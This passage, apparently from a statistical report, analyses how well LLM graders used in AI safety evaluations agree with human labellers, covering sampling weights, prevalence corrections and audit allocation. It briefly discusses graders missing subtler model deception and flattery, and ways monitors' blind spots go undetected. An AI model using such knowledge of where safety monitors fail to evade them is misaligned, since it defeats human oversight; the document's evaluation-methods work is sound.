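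The researchers then drew 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules. Agreement fell to 82.2% and kappa to 0.65. With samples this small, the drop could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the first 90 were unusually easy. The second study is more informative because it gives figures for each rule. Kappa was 0.95 for invented personal details but only 0.42 for deferring to users who are wrong. On flattery, the grader agreed with labellers 70% of the time, compared with 90% agreement among the labellers themselves.

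The way the benchmark was built makes violations far more common in it than in ordinary conversation. Its researchers started with about 561,000 casual exchanges with ChatGPT and used a series of model graders to find 1,047 likely violations. They then added messages rewritten to provoke more. A check entered the benchmark only if Opus 4.6 had found a violation of that rule in an older model's reply. The kappa of 0.65 therefore applies to this collection, but not to monitoring everyday use. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.82 and violations occurred in 1% of replies, kappa would be about 0.07.

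Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same responses. The graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96 between any two graders, but GPT-5.4 agreed with people on only 71.7% of the 180 responses, with a kappa of 0.44. The models' violation rates ranged so widely that a grader could misgrade many responses and still produce almost the same ranking.

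The size of the differences varied more between graders. With Opus 4.6 as the grader, the violation rates were 13.6% for Grok 4.7 and 28.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, a gap of about 15 points. With GPT-5.4, they were 18.9% and 41.2%, a gap of about 22 points. The researchers had revised the rules until Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, so another model may interpret the same wording differently.

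### How much inflation the published figures reveal

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, also in the table, used an expert's labels for a random sample of 320 of 32,340 responses, stratified by features such as model and topic. The researchers didn't select responses by the grader's labels, so the sample is less likely to distort the mix of easy and hard items. Kappa was 0.67 overall and 0.52 on whether the model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim.

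| Evaluation | How the researchers chose the items | Items | Agreement with humans | Distribution of scores or labels | Sampling weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | From across the score range, 12 behaviours | 40 | Spearman 0.86 | Three bands, for the 40 only | None reported |
| Law-discovery benchmark | Equal numbers per model, spread over the grader's output levels | 135 per grader | Kappa 0.77 and 0.82, weighted kappa 0.84 | Nearly even in the sample, natural rate for recall | None, figures limited to the sample |
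| *SciIntBench* | 200 per version of the request | 1,000 | Kappa 0.857 | Refusal rates for the whole benchmark | Not needed for the versions |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first study | Not stated | 90 | Kappa 0.71 | Violation rates for the whole benchmark | None reported |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second study | 20 per rule | 180 | Kappa 0.65 | Violation rates for the whole benchmark | None reported |
| *Epistemic Authority* | Random within strata | 320 | Kappa 0.67 | Label shares for all responses | None reported |

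*SciIntBench* has the clearest inflation that readers can calculate, with kappa falling from 0.857 to about 0.77 when it covers only the misconduct requests. The inflation comes from how the researchers combined the labels, not from which responses they chose. In the law-discovery benchmark, the even spread could have raised or lowered the memory grader's kappa.

Bloom's correlation of 0.86 may be inflated, but this has not been demonstrated. The estimates here treat it as an ordinary Pearson correlation and assume the 40 transcripts were spread evenly from 1 to 10, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If most transcripts in the population score 1 and the population's standard deviation is 1.9, the range correction lowers the correlation to about 0.74. But Bloom writes scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and some models show it often. If half the transcripts in the population scored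 2 and half scored 9, the standard deviation would be 3.5, larger than the sample's, and the correction would raise the correlation to about 0.90.

Bloom's grader has already scored all 19,200 transcripts behind the published results. Comparing the distribution of those scores with the distribution for the 40 transcripts would show which of these cases is closer to the truth and whether many transcripts score near the threshold of 7.

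## Recovering population figures from an uneven sample

A developer who knows each transcript's chance of being chosen for labelling can correct for uneven sampling by applying sampling weights. The weighted sample gives an estimate of the confusion table for the whole target population, which counts the transcripts that both the grader and humans flag, that only the grader flags, that only humans flag, and that both pass. Every agreement statistic for verdicts can be calculated from those four counts.

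### Rebuilding the confusion table

Suppose a grader scores 10,000 transcripts and flags only the high-scoring ones. People label 100 transcripts drawn at random from each of three score groups.

| Score group | Transcripts | Grader's verdict | Labelled | Bad ones found | Sampling weight | Estimated bad in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,400 | pass | 100 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Middle | 400 | pass | 100 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
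| High | 200 | flag | 100 | 80 | 2 | 160 |

A transcript in the low group had a 100 in 9,400 chance of selection, so its weight is 94. Adding up the transcripts' weights in each cell of the sample's confusion table gives the population's confusion table.

| | Bad, by human label | Good, by human label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Grader passes | 214 | 9,586 | 9,800 |
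| Total | 374 | 9,626 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 160 / 374 = 0.43, and prevalence is 374 / 10,000 = 3.7%, nearly twice the grader's figure of 2%. The next table compares these results with the unweighted results from the same labels.

| Statistic | Low and high groups only | All 300 labels, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 89.5% | 83.0% | 97.5% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
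| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.996 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence | 40.5% | 37.0% | 3.7% |

Compared with using the extremes alone, weighting raises percent agreement by 8 points but lowers kappa by 0.24 and cuts sensitivity by more than half. Agreement rises because the grader's passes, which are 98% correct, make up 98% of the total instead of half. Sensitivity falls because the one miss in the low group counts as 94, and the middle group adds another 120 misses. A developer who looked only at the change in agreement would draw the wrong conclusion about the grader.

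The middle column shows that labelling the middle group is not enough by itself. Without weights, the 30 misses in that group count far too much relative to the passes in the low group. Sensitivity is also still much too high, because the misses in the low group count too little.

The developer can use the same weights to estimate a population average or correlation from scores, by multiplying each item's contribution to every sum by its weight. Unlike the range formula, weighting doesn't assume a straight-line relationship or constant scatter.

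Pinterest uses sampling weights every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The system samples each item with a probability proportional to its views times the sum of a risk score and a small constant. The constant gives items with very low risk scores a chance of being selected. The risk score affects only which items the system selects, so if it becomes less accurate, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives the same reason for using even a poor classifier to divide comments into groups, as long as people decide the final labels.

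Researchers who make maps from satellite images have a similar problem, because they can check only a few places on the ground or in sharper images. CEOS's *Land Cover protocol* (2025) tells them to give every unit of the map a known, nonzero chance of being selected and to weight the results accordingly. It also advises against measuring a forest's area by counting the map's forest pixels, because the map's errors bias the count. A grader's errors likewise bias its flag rate when that rate is reported as the failure rate.

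### What a single missed transcript does to the estimate

Weighting removes the bias but can leave a lot of uncertainty. The low group's estimate of 94 bad transcripts is based on finding one bad transcript in a sample of 100. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.025% to 5.4%, so the group could contain between about 2 and 512 bad transcripts. If the estimates for the other two groups are right, that range puts the grader's sensitivity between 0.20 and 0.57.

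| Bad transcripts found among the 100 low scores | Sensitivity | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 5.6% |

Changing the label on a single low-scoring transcript would move the sensitivity by 9 to 14 points, so it is worth having a second person read any miss with a large weight. Pinterest similarly has experts review the items that most influence its estimate before it accepts a jump in the measured rate.

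*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of a stratified estimate of accuracy as

variance = Σ W² × V,

where W is a group's share of the population and V is the variance of the estimate within that group. The same formula works for prevalence. In the example it gives a standard error of about 0.96 percentage points, and the low group contributes 96% of the variance. The middle and high groups received two thirds of the labels but contribute almost none of it.

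Dobi and colleagues also report an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each label. Here it is 113, which suggests that the 300 labels are as informative as 113 random ones. That figure is much too low for prevalence, because the formula does not account for the large differences between groups in how many bad transcripts they contain. A simple random sample would need about 390 labels to estimate prevalence with the same standard error.

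Stratifying can help more with sensitivity, because a random sample contains few positives. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on a language-model classifier by drawing 60 items from each tenth of the score range, weighting the results, and repeating the exercise 1,000 times. Stratifying reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 under random sampling to 0.014. The spread of the precision estimate fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

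### Groups that nobody could have labelled

If the developer had never labelled the middle group and had applied weights to the other two, sensitivity would be 160 / 254 = 0.63 and kappa would be 0.70. Both are closer to the truth than the unweighted figures, but the analysis still leaves out 400 transcripts and more than half of the grader's misses.

Weighting can't fix this, because those transcripts had no chance of being selected. The developer can only work out how much the missing group might change the results. If none of its 400 transcripts are bad, sensitivity is 0.63 and prevalence is 2.5%. If all of them are bad, sensitivity is 0.24 and prevalence is 6.5%. Kappa could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.70, even before allowing for sampling error in the two labeled groups.

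Adding up the weights reveals the gap, because they total 9,600 instead of 10,000. But this check fails if the developer treats all 9,800 passes as one group and labels only those with low scores. Each of these labels then gets a weight of 98, the weights total 10,000, and the estimated sensitivity is 0.62. The developer has assumed, without evidence, that middle-scoring transcripts are bad at the same rate as low-scoring ones.

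### Correcting a reported rate with sensitivity and specificity

Often the developer mainly wants to know the true failure rate, and may want it for a new batch of transcripts that nobody has labelled. Epidemiologists estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test in much the same way. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that takes the formula for q, the share of items a test flags, and solves it for the prevalence π:

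π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if every transcript were good. The denominator is Youden's J. If J is zero, the grader flags good and bad transcripts equally often, so its flag rate contains no information about prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails in this case.

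With the weighted figures from the example, the numerator is 0.02 + 0.9958 − 1 = 0.0158 and J is 0.4237, which gives 3.7% again. With the unweighted figures from the low and high groups, the formula gives −18% because the false-alarm rate in that sample is 17%. A rate that high is impossible in a population where the grader flags only 2% of transcripts.

A negative result is at least obviously wrong. Suppose instead that the developer estimates specificity correctly but measures sensitivity on blatant cases and gets 0.95. The corrected rate is then 1.7%, which looks reasonable but is further from the true 3.7% than the uncorrected 2%.

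Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the correction often gives negative rates even in ordinary use, and that researchers tend to treat sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the correction for graders and include this uncertainty. If the grader scores n transcripts and people label m₁ bad and m₀ good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

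[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + π² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J².

Dividing by J² makes the correction noisy when the grader is weak. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with error rates of 10% and 30%, using 200 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the grader's raw rate almost never did. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six models' win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

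Instead of using the grader, the developer could count the bad transcripts in a random sample with the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader is more precise than this count. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, their condition holds only for prevalences between about 17% and 83%. At 5% prevalence, the corrected rate would need about three times as many random labels as the count to be equally precise. None of the seven judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

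False alarms distort the reported rate most when the behaviour is rare. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction when the estimated false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate or the grader's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect.

### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the labels more directly. It takes the grader's rate and adds the average difference between the human and grader labels in a random validation sample:

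π = q + average(human − grader),

where each label is 1 for bad and 0 for good. In the example population the human rate is 3.74% and the grader's is 2%, so a random sample would give an average difference of about 1.74 points, and adding it gives 3.74%. The method doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

Its variance is q(1 − q)/n + var(human − grader)/m, where m is the number of labels. The second term is small if the grader rarely disagrees with people. But a poor grader can make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone, so a later version, PPI++, adds a factor λ that controls how much the grader counts:

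π = human rate in the sample + λ × (q − grader's rate in the sample).

With λ = 0 the grader has no influence, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely human and grader labels vary together, and is about 0.75 in the example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. For the example, with 300 random labels and a true rate of 3.7%, they give the following standard errors.

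| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.10 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.60 |
| PPI | 0.93 |
| PPI++ | 0.90 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, PPI always has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also show that no method is better than PPI++ for yes-or-no labels in that setting. They assume, among other things, that the labelled items are a simple random sample. With the unweighted labels from the low and high groups, PPI gives −7.5%.

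Survey statisticians used this idea before it had its current name. They call the version with λ = 1 a difference estimator and the version with a slope fitted to the data a regression estimator, and the CEOS protocol recommends both for measuring land cover. It cites a case in which regression on map data reduced the standard error for tree loss in Peru from 9.1% to 5.1%. Without the map data, the same reduction would have required about three times as many labels.

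### Kim's two-stage design

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, combines the correction in PPI with sampling weights, so the labels no longer have to be a simple random sample. In the first stage a grader scores every item. In the second stage people label some of them, and the researcher decides in advance how likely each item is to be chosen. The estimated rate is

π = (1/N) × Σ [p + (d/s) × (y − p)],

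where N is the number of items, p is the prediction of the human label from the grader's output, s is the item's chance of selection, and y is the human label. The indicator d is 1 if people labelled the item and 0 if they didn't, in which case only the prediction counts.

In the example, the prediction can be the grader's verdict. The grader flags 200 transcripts. Among the labelled flags, people find 20 false alarms, each with a weight of 2, which subtracts 40. The 30 misses in the middle group add 120, and the one miss in the low group adds 94. The total is 200 − 40 + 120 + 94 = 374, the same as in the weighted table.

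Kim's estimator and weighting alone give the same estimate here because the grader gives every transcript in a group the same verdict, so the prediction cancels out. Kim's estimator can be more precise when the predictions vary within a group, for example because they use each transcript's exact score.

Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The researcher sets the probabilities, so the estimate remains valid even if the grader is bad. A bad grader makes the estimate less precise, so the developer needs more labels.

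Kim's formula for the number of labels starts from n*, the number a study would need without a grader. If every item has the same chance of selection, it can be rearranged to

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human label and its prediction. With n* = 200, ρ² = 0.70 and 2,000 graded items, 65 human labels are enough. Having the grader score more items helps less and less, because n can never fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

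The developer has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and Kim warns that an unrepresentative pilot can make the estimate too high. Extreme-case sampling raises it to 0.65 on the 200 labels from the low and high groups, compared with 0.33 in the population. A developer who wanted the precision of 400 random labels would calculate that 145 are enough, but would actually need 272. With 145, the study would be only about as precise as one with 215 labels and no grader.

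### How many labels a grader can save

Kim's minimum is closely related to an earlier result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. They prove that, for yes-or-no scores and random labelling, no unbiased method can use a grader to make human labels more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as valuable, however many items the grader scores. In the 10,000-transcript example, the limit is 1.5, so 300 random labels combined with the grader can never be worth more than about 450 without it.

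Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers models that perform at least as well as the judge. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. They see this as a problem at the frontier, where the newest models may be better than any available judge.

The theorem is even more restrictive when misbehaviour is rare. In a safety test, the success rate is the share of transcripts without the misbehaviour, which is also how often a grader that passed every transcript would agree with humans. If 1% of transcripts contain the misbehaviour, the limit of two applies to every grader that agrees with humans 50% to 99% of the time. The actual saving can be much smaller. A grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 makes human labels up to 2.8 times as valuable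 when 50% of transcripts contain the misbehaviour, but at most 1.07 times as valuable when 1% do.

A grader that usually agrees with humans may still not reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, even if the grader is unbiased. For example, if 1% of transcripts were bad, a grader that flagged 1% at random would agree with humans 98% of the time. It would report the right failure rate on average, but its verdicts would be unrelated to the human ones.

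In experiments with the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, labels became more than twice as valuable only when strong judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor stayed below two for all six models. Dorner and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no verdicts of one judge, Llama 3.1 405B, with the probability it assigned to the tested model's answer when predicting the next token. This raised the factor somewhat, but not above two for the strongest model tested. These judges are now old, and a better one can further reduce the number of labels needed. If a judge makes half as many errors as the tested model, the theoretical limit on the factor rises from two to four.

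The theorem also assumes that every item is equally likely to be labelled. Dorner and colleagues say stratified sampling may do somewhat better, though in their tests a judge rarely more than doubled the value of labels that were already stratified.

### Using old labels for a new model

These methods all work best when the labelled transcripts come from the evaluation whose failure rate the developer wants to report. If the developer reuses the labels for a new model or new scenarios, something measured in the old evaluation has to stay the same in the new one. Lee and colleagues compare what each of the methods above assumes, along with a method that carries over precision and negative predictive value, two values that the Begg and Greenes correction also uses.

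The next table applies each method to the example grader. In the first column of results, the developer uses the unweighted labels from the low and high groups. In the other two, the developer uses the correct weighted figures from the original population, but the transcripts have changed. In the second column, the behaviour is more common but no harder to recognise. In the third, its frequency is unchanged but it is subtler, and sensitivity falls from 0.43 to 0.25.

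| Method | What it takes from the old labels | Extremes only, true rate 3.7% | More common, true rate 10% | Subtler, true rate 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 2.0% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | −18.1% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| PPI | Average difference between human and grader | −7.5% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Predictive values | Precision and negative predictive value | 2.6% | 5.8% | 3.2% |

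Of the three corrections, only Rogan–Gladen handles a change in prevalence, so Lee and colleagues prefer it when the labels come from an older dataset. But it does worst when the behaviour becomes harder to recognise, because this spectrum effect changes sensitivity or specificity, which the correction assumes are fixed.

Dividing by J also magnifies any such change. If the example grader's specificity fell by one percentage point in the new evaluation, its raw flag rate would rise by about one point and its corrected rate by 2.3 points.

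Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a serious failure of this kind on real data. Two judges assessed answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, the judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

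Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Correcting each model separately gave a difference near zero, but with an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

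Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, and the difference between the values, before using a shared correction. A small difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the data were compatible with equal values of J, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

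If the developer knows what makes the grader's error rates vary, it can estimate them separately for different groups of responses. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing responses into groups, such as short and long ones, correcting each group's rate and then averaging. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a likelihood method that also allows error rates to differ between groups, and finds that this improves the estimates when the rates do differ. Each group needs its own labels, though, and the groups have to reflect what changes the grader's error rates. Dividing responses by length won't help if the new model's deception is subtler in both short and long responses.

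Pinterest checks its grader on random subsamples of the same daily sample it uses to measure prevalence. Dobi and colleagues chose this because a grader may make more mistakes on high-risk or widely viewed content, and a validation set assembled for convenience would then give the wrong error rates.

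## Choosing items for human audit

Sampling weights work only if the developer chose the items at random with known probabilities. The developer still has to decide which kinds of items to sample more often for human labeling, and the best choice depends on what the audit is for.

### Starting from the purpose

| Purpose | Items to label | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often a behaviour occurs | Random items from every score group | Weighted failure rate |
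| Limit how many bad transcripts the grader could be missing | Random passes, mostly low-scoring | Upper limit on the miss rate |
| Check the threshold | Random items on both sides of it | Share of bad transcripts at each score |
| Compare two models | Both models' responses to the same scenarios | Difference between weighted rates |
| Improve the grading prompt | Anything likely to expose a mistake | Mistakes to fix, but no agreement figure |

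The earlier population of 10,000 transcripts illustrates the threshold check. In it, 1% of the 9,400 low scorers, 30% of the 400 middle scorers and 80% of the 200 high scorers were bad. If the developer lowered the threshold to include the middle group, the grader would catch 280 of the 374 bad transcripts instead of 160, but its false alarms would rise from 40 to 320. That might be worthwhile if people review every flag, but not if the developer publishes the flag rate, which would rise from 2% to 6% when the true rate is 3.7%. Without labels from the middle group, the developer couldn't see how many more bad transcripts the grader caught or how many more false alarms it raised.

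Comparing models is different because the error that matters is the error in the estimated difference between them. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) replayed audits on datasets that people had already labelled in full, which let them check each estimate against the right answer. In one dataset, 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions. Shifting labels towards score groups where the automatic scores implied more uncertainty reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems at 250 labels each. But with 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for sampling each group in proportion to its size.

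If people label the same questions for two systems, the errors in the two estimates partly cancel when the estimates are subtracted. Shifting the labels weakened this cancellation, which explained most of the extra error for the average pair of systems. For the best system and its closest rivals, the extra error came mainly from noisier individual estimates.

Transcripts labelled to improve the prompt don't need to be a random sample. A developer can look for mistakes wherever they seem likely, such as in transcripts on which two graders disagree. But the developer should not reuse those transcripts to validate the grader. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on the same 100 labelled transcripts, and each has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 90% by luck. Prompts for the same model usually share many errors, so the real inflation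 is smaller, but the best score is still biased upward.

It's safest to separate the tuning and validation sets by scenario before anyone reads the transcripts, because transcripts from one scenario can be nearly identical. The developer should also choose the threshold using the tuning set. If the developer makes more changes after a disappointing validation, the validation set has become a tuning set and validating again requires new labels.

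### Dividing 300 labels among three score groups

To estimate a failure rate as precisely as possible, a developer should give each group labels in proportion to its size times its spread. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. With n labels in total, group h gets

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N S,

where N is the number of transcripts in a group and S is the standard deviation of the human labels in it. For yes-or-no labels, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of bad transcripts.

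| Score group | Transcripts | Share bad | Spread | Size × spread | Labels out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,400 | 1% | 0.099 | 935 | 234 |
| Middle | 400 | 30% | 0.458 | 183 | 46 |
| High | 200 | 80% | 0.400 | 80 | 20 |

Nearly all the low-scoring transcripts are fine, yet they get 78% of the labels because there are so many of them. Each transcript in the middle group is still almost five times as likely to be chosen as one in the low group.

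The next table compares this division with some alternatives. It gives approximate standard errors in percentage points.

| Method | Low / middle / high | Failure rate | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 282 / 12 / 6 | 1.10 | 15 | 16 |
| Proportional to size | 282 / 12 / 6 | 0.83 | 10 | 16 |
| Equal | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.96 | 11 | 4 |
| Neyman | 234 / 46 / 20 | 0.69 | 8 | 9 |
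| Neyman, at least 50 per group | 200 / 50 / 50 | 0.72 | 8 | 6 |

Neyman allocation gives the best estimate of the failure rate and a good estimate of sensitivity, but 20 labels on flagged transcripts are too few to estimate precision well. Raising the two smaller groups to 50 labels solves much of this problem and barely worsens the other two estimates.

A different split is best if the labels will feed a Rogan–Gladen correction for a new batch of transcripts. For an accurate grader, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when the number of human-labelled good transcripts per bad one is about

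(1/q − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate),

where q is the share of transcripts the grader flags. If the grader flags 10% and its two error rates are equal, the best ratio is nine to one. A sample balanced between good and bad would put far too many of its labels on the bad ones.

### When the spread is unknown

However, nobody knows the spreads before labelling starts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about Neyman allocation and also warns that equal allocation can neglect the groups that contain most of the outputs. A developer has to estimate the spreads from an earlier audit, a small pilot or the grader's own confidence.

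The grader's confidence can be badly wrong. Liu and colleagues found that for one of the 19 systems, the automatic scores in the top group were almost 1, which implied hardly any spread, but people rejected 23% of the group's answers. Allocating labels based on these scores cut the group's share from 25 labels to 5 and raised the squared error by 72%. For another system, the five lowest groups actually had no spread, and moving labels out of them halved the squared error. Making the predicted probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 comparisons.

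A small pilot can mislead in a similar way. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that, in experiments with two treatment groups, Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than splitting the subjects equally, especially if the groups have similar spreads or contain rare extreme values. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) traces the worst failures to pilots whose estimated spread is close to zero.

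When a behaviour is rare, a pilot will usually miss it. If a pilot covers 30 low-scoring transcripts and 1% of that group is bad, the readers will find no bad ones 74% of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, so the formula assigns the group no more labels. The developer would estimate a failure rate of about 2.8% instead of 3.7%, with a misleadingly small standard error.

Even with a good pilot, simply averaging the pilot labels with the later ones biases the estimate if auditors used the pilot results to decide how many more labels each group gets. Liu and colleagues measured biases of up to 1.8 percentage points, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

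As a simpler starting point, they recommend dividing the items into five to ten score groups, sampling each in proportion to its size and weighting the results. Fewer groups may be better if there are few labels. In eight comparisons on chatbot preferences, sampling without score groups gave a squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them. Once the labels were spread over ten groups, the best linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference would have removed only another 1% to 5% of the error.

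This advice is for estimating an average. When a behaviour is rare, proportional sampling leaves very few labels for the flagged transcripts, so a developer who also wants to know precision should set a minimum number of labels for that group. Neyman allocation needs only rough estimates of the spread within each group. If the developer guessed that 3% of the low group was bad instead of 1%, it would give 258, 29 and 13 labels, and the standard error of the failure rate would be 0.71 percentage points instead of 0.69.

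### Finding no misses among 100 low scores

A floor is most important in the low group, where finding nothing proves less than it seems to. If a share m of the group is bad, the chance that n random transcripts include no bad ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the rule works for samples of more than 30, and a drug may still cause a side effect that nobody in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require companies to use the rule for these side effects.

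With 100 low-scoring transcripts and no misses, the limit is about 3%, or 282 of the 9,400.

| Low-scoring transcripts read, none bad | Upper limit on the miss rate | Bad transcripts that could remain | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 940 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% | 282 | 28% |
| 300 | 1% | 94 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 52% |

The last column assumes that the other two groups contain 160 caught and 120 missed bad transcripts, as in the example. If the low group contained no bad transcripts, sensitivity would be 57%. A developer who reads 100 transcripts from the low group and finds none bad therefore knows only that sensitivity is between 28% and 57%. Even if 1% of the group is bad, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no bad transcripts.

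A developer who wants more certainty can replace 0.05 in the formula with a smaller value. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends flexibility in choosing the confidence level for small safety studies. Using 0.01, which corresponds to 99% confidence, gives a limit of about 4.5% for 100 clean transcripts.

The limit assumes that the readers notice every bad transcript. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises from 3% to about 3.7%. Each subgroup also has its own limit. If the 100 transcripts were split evenly across ten behaviours, the limit for any one behaviour would be 26%.

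### Metric Match and samples chosen to be typical

Random samples can be unlucky, especially when they are small. *Metric Match*, published in June 2026, tries to avoid unlucky samples by using other models as stand-ins for people. It works as follows:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. The developer calculates how closely the judge agrees with each of the other models over all items, and averages the results.
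3. The developer draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label, and calculates the same average for each.
4. People label the subset whose average is closest to the one for all items. The judge's agreement with people on that subset is the estimate.

*Metric Match* tested its method in 75 settings, each pairing one of five judges with one of 15 kinds of human rating of stories, summaries and medical texts. Each setting had 300 labelled items, and the selection was repeated 40 times with samples of 5 to 50 items. On average, the paper reports an estimation error 18.7% lower than with random choice, and the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. The error fell by 26.7% for the intraclass correlation but by only 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, an earlier paper from the same group by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, tried seven other ways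 of choosing items and reported gains in precision of up to 41%.

The method's average error was lower than that of random sampling in 84% of comparisons. But a developer does only one audit, and in a single trial the method had a lower error than a random sample 54% of the time. With 50 labels, it had the lower error in slightly less than half of the single trials, although its average error was still usually lower. Its advantage at that size must come mostly from avoiding very bad samples.

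*Metric Match* also beat sampling equal numbers of items at each of the judge's scores, with a lower average error in 79% of comparisons. This is useful evidence against a common practice, but it doesn't show that equal sampling inflated the agreement figures, because the paper reports only the size of the errors, not whether the estimates were too high or too low. The researchers also didn't weight the equal samples by how common each score was, which is the obvious way to improve them.

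The method depends on the other models disagreeing with the judge on roughly the same items as people do. It did poorly when the judge was bad. On one kind of rating, where the judges' intraclass correlation with people was about zero, its average error was lower than random sampling's in only 20% of comparisons. When small, weak models guided the choice of items for a strong judge, the error was 34% higher than with random choice. A developer whose judge is a new frontier model may have only weaker models to compare it with. If all the models share a blind spot, the chosen subset can look typical without revealing it.

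The researchers accept some bias in exchange for a smaller average error. They argue that an unbiased estimate isn't much use if it varies wildly, and note that small random samples can also give slightly biased correlations. This argument is reasonable for an early check with 20 labels from an expensive specialist, but weaker for a safety evaluation with several hundred labels, where the gain is small and readers need an interval they can trust.

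Random sampling with known probabilities lets a developer calculate such an interval, even if the grader and every other model make the same mistakes. The developer can also use the same labels to estimate a failure rate, a sensitivity or a correlation, while *Metric Match* chooses its subset to suit one statistic. Sampling randomly within score groups already prevents many unrepresentative samples and keeps these advantages. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (2026) takes this approach for graders that judge whether a document is relevant to a search.

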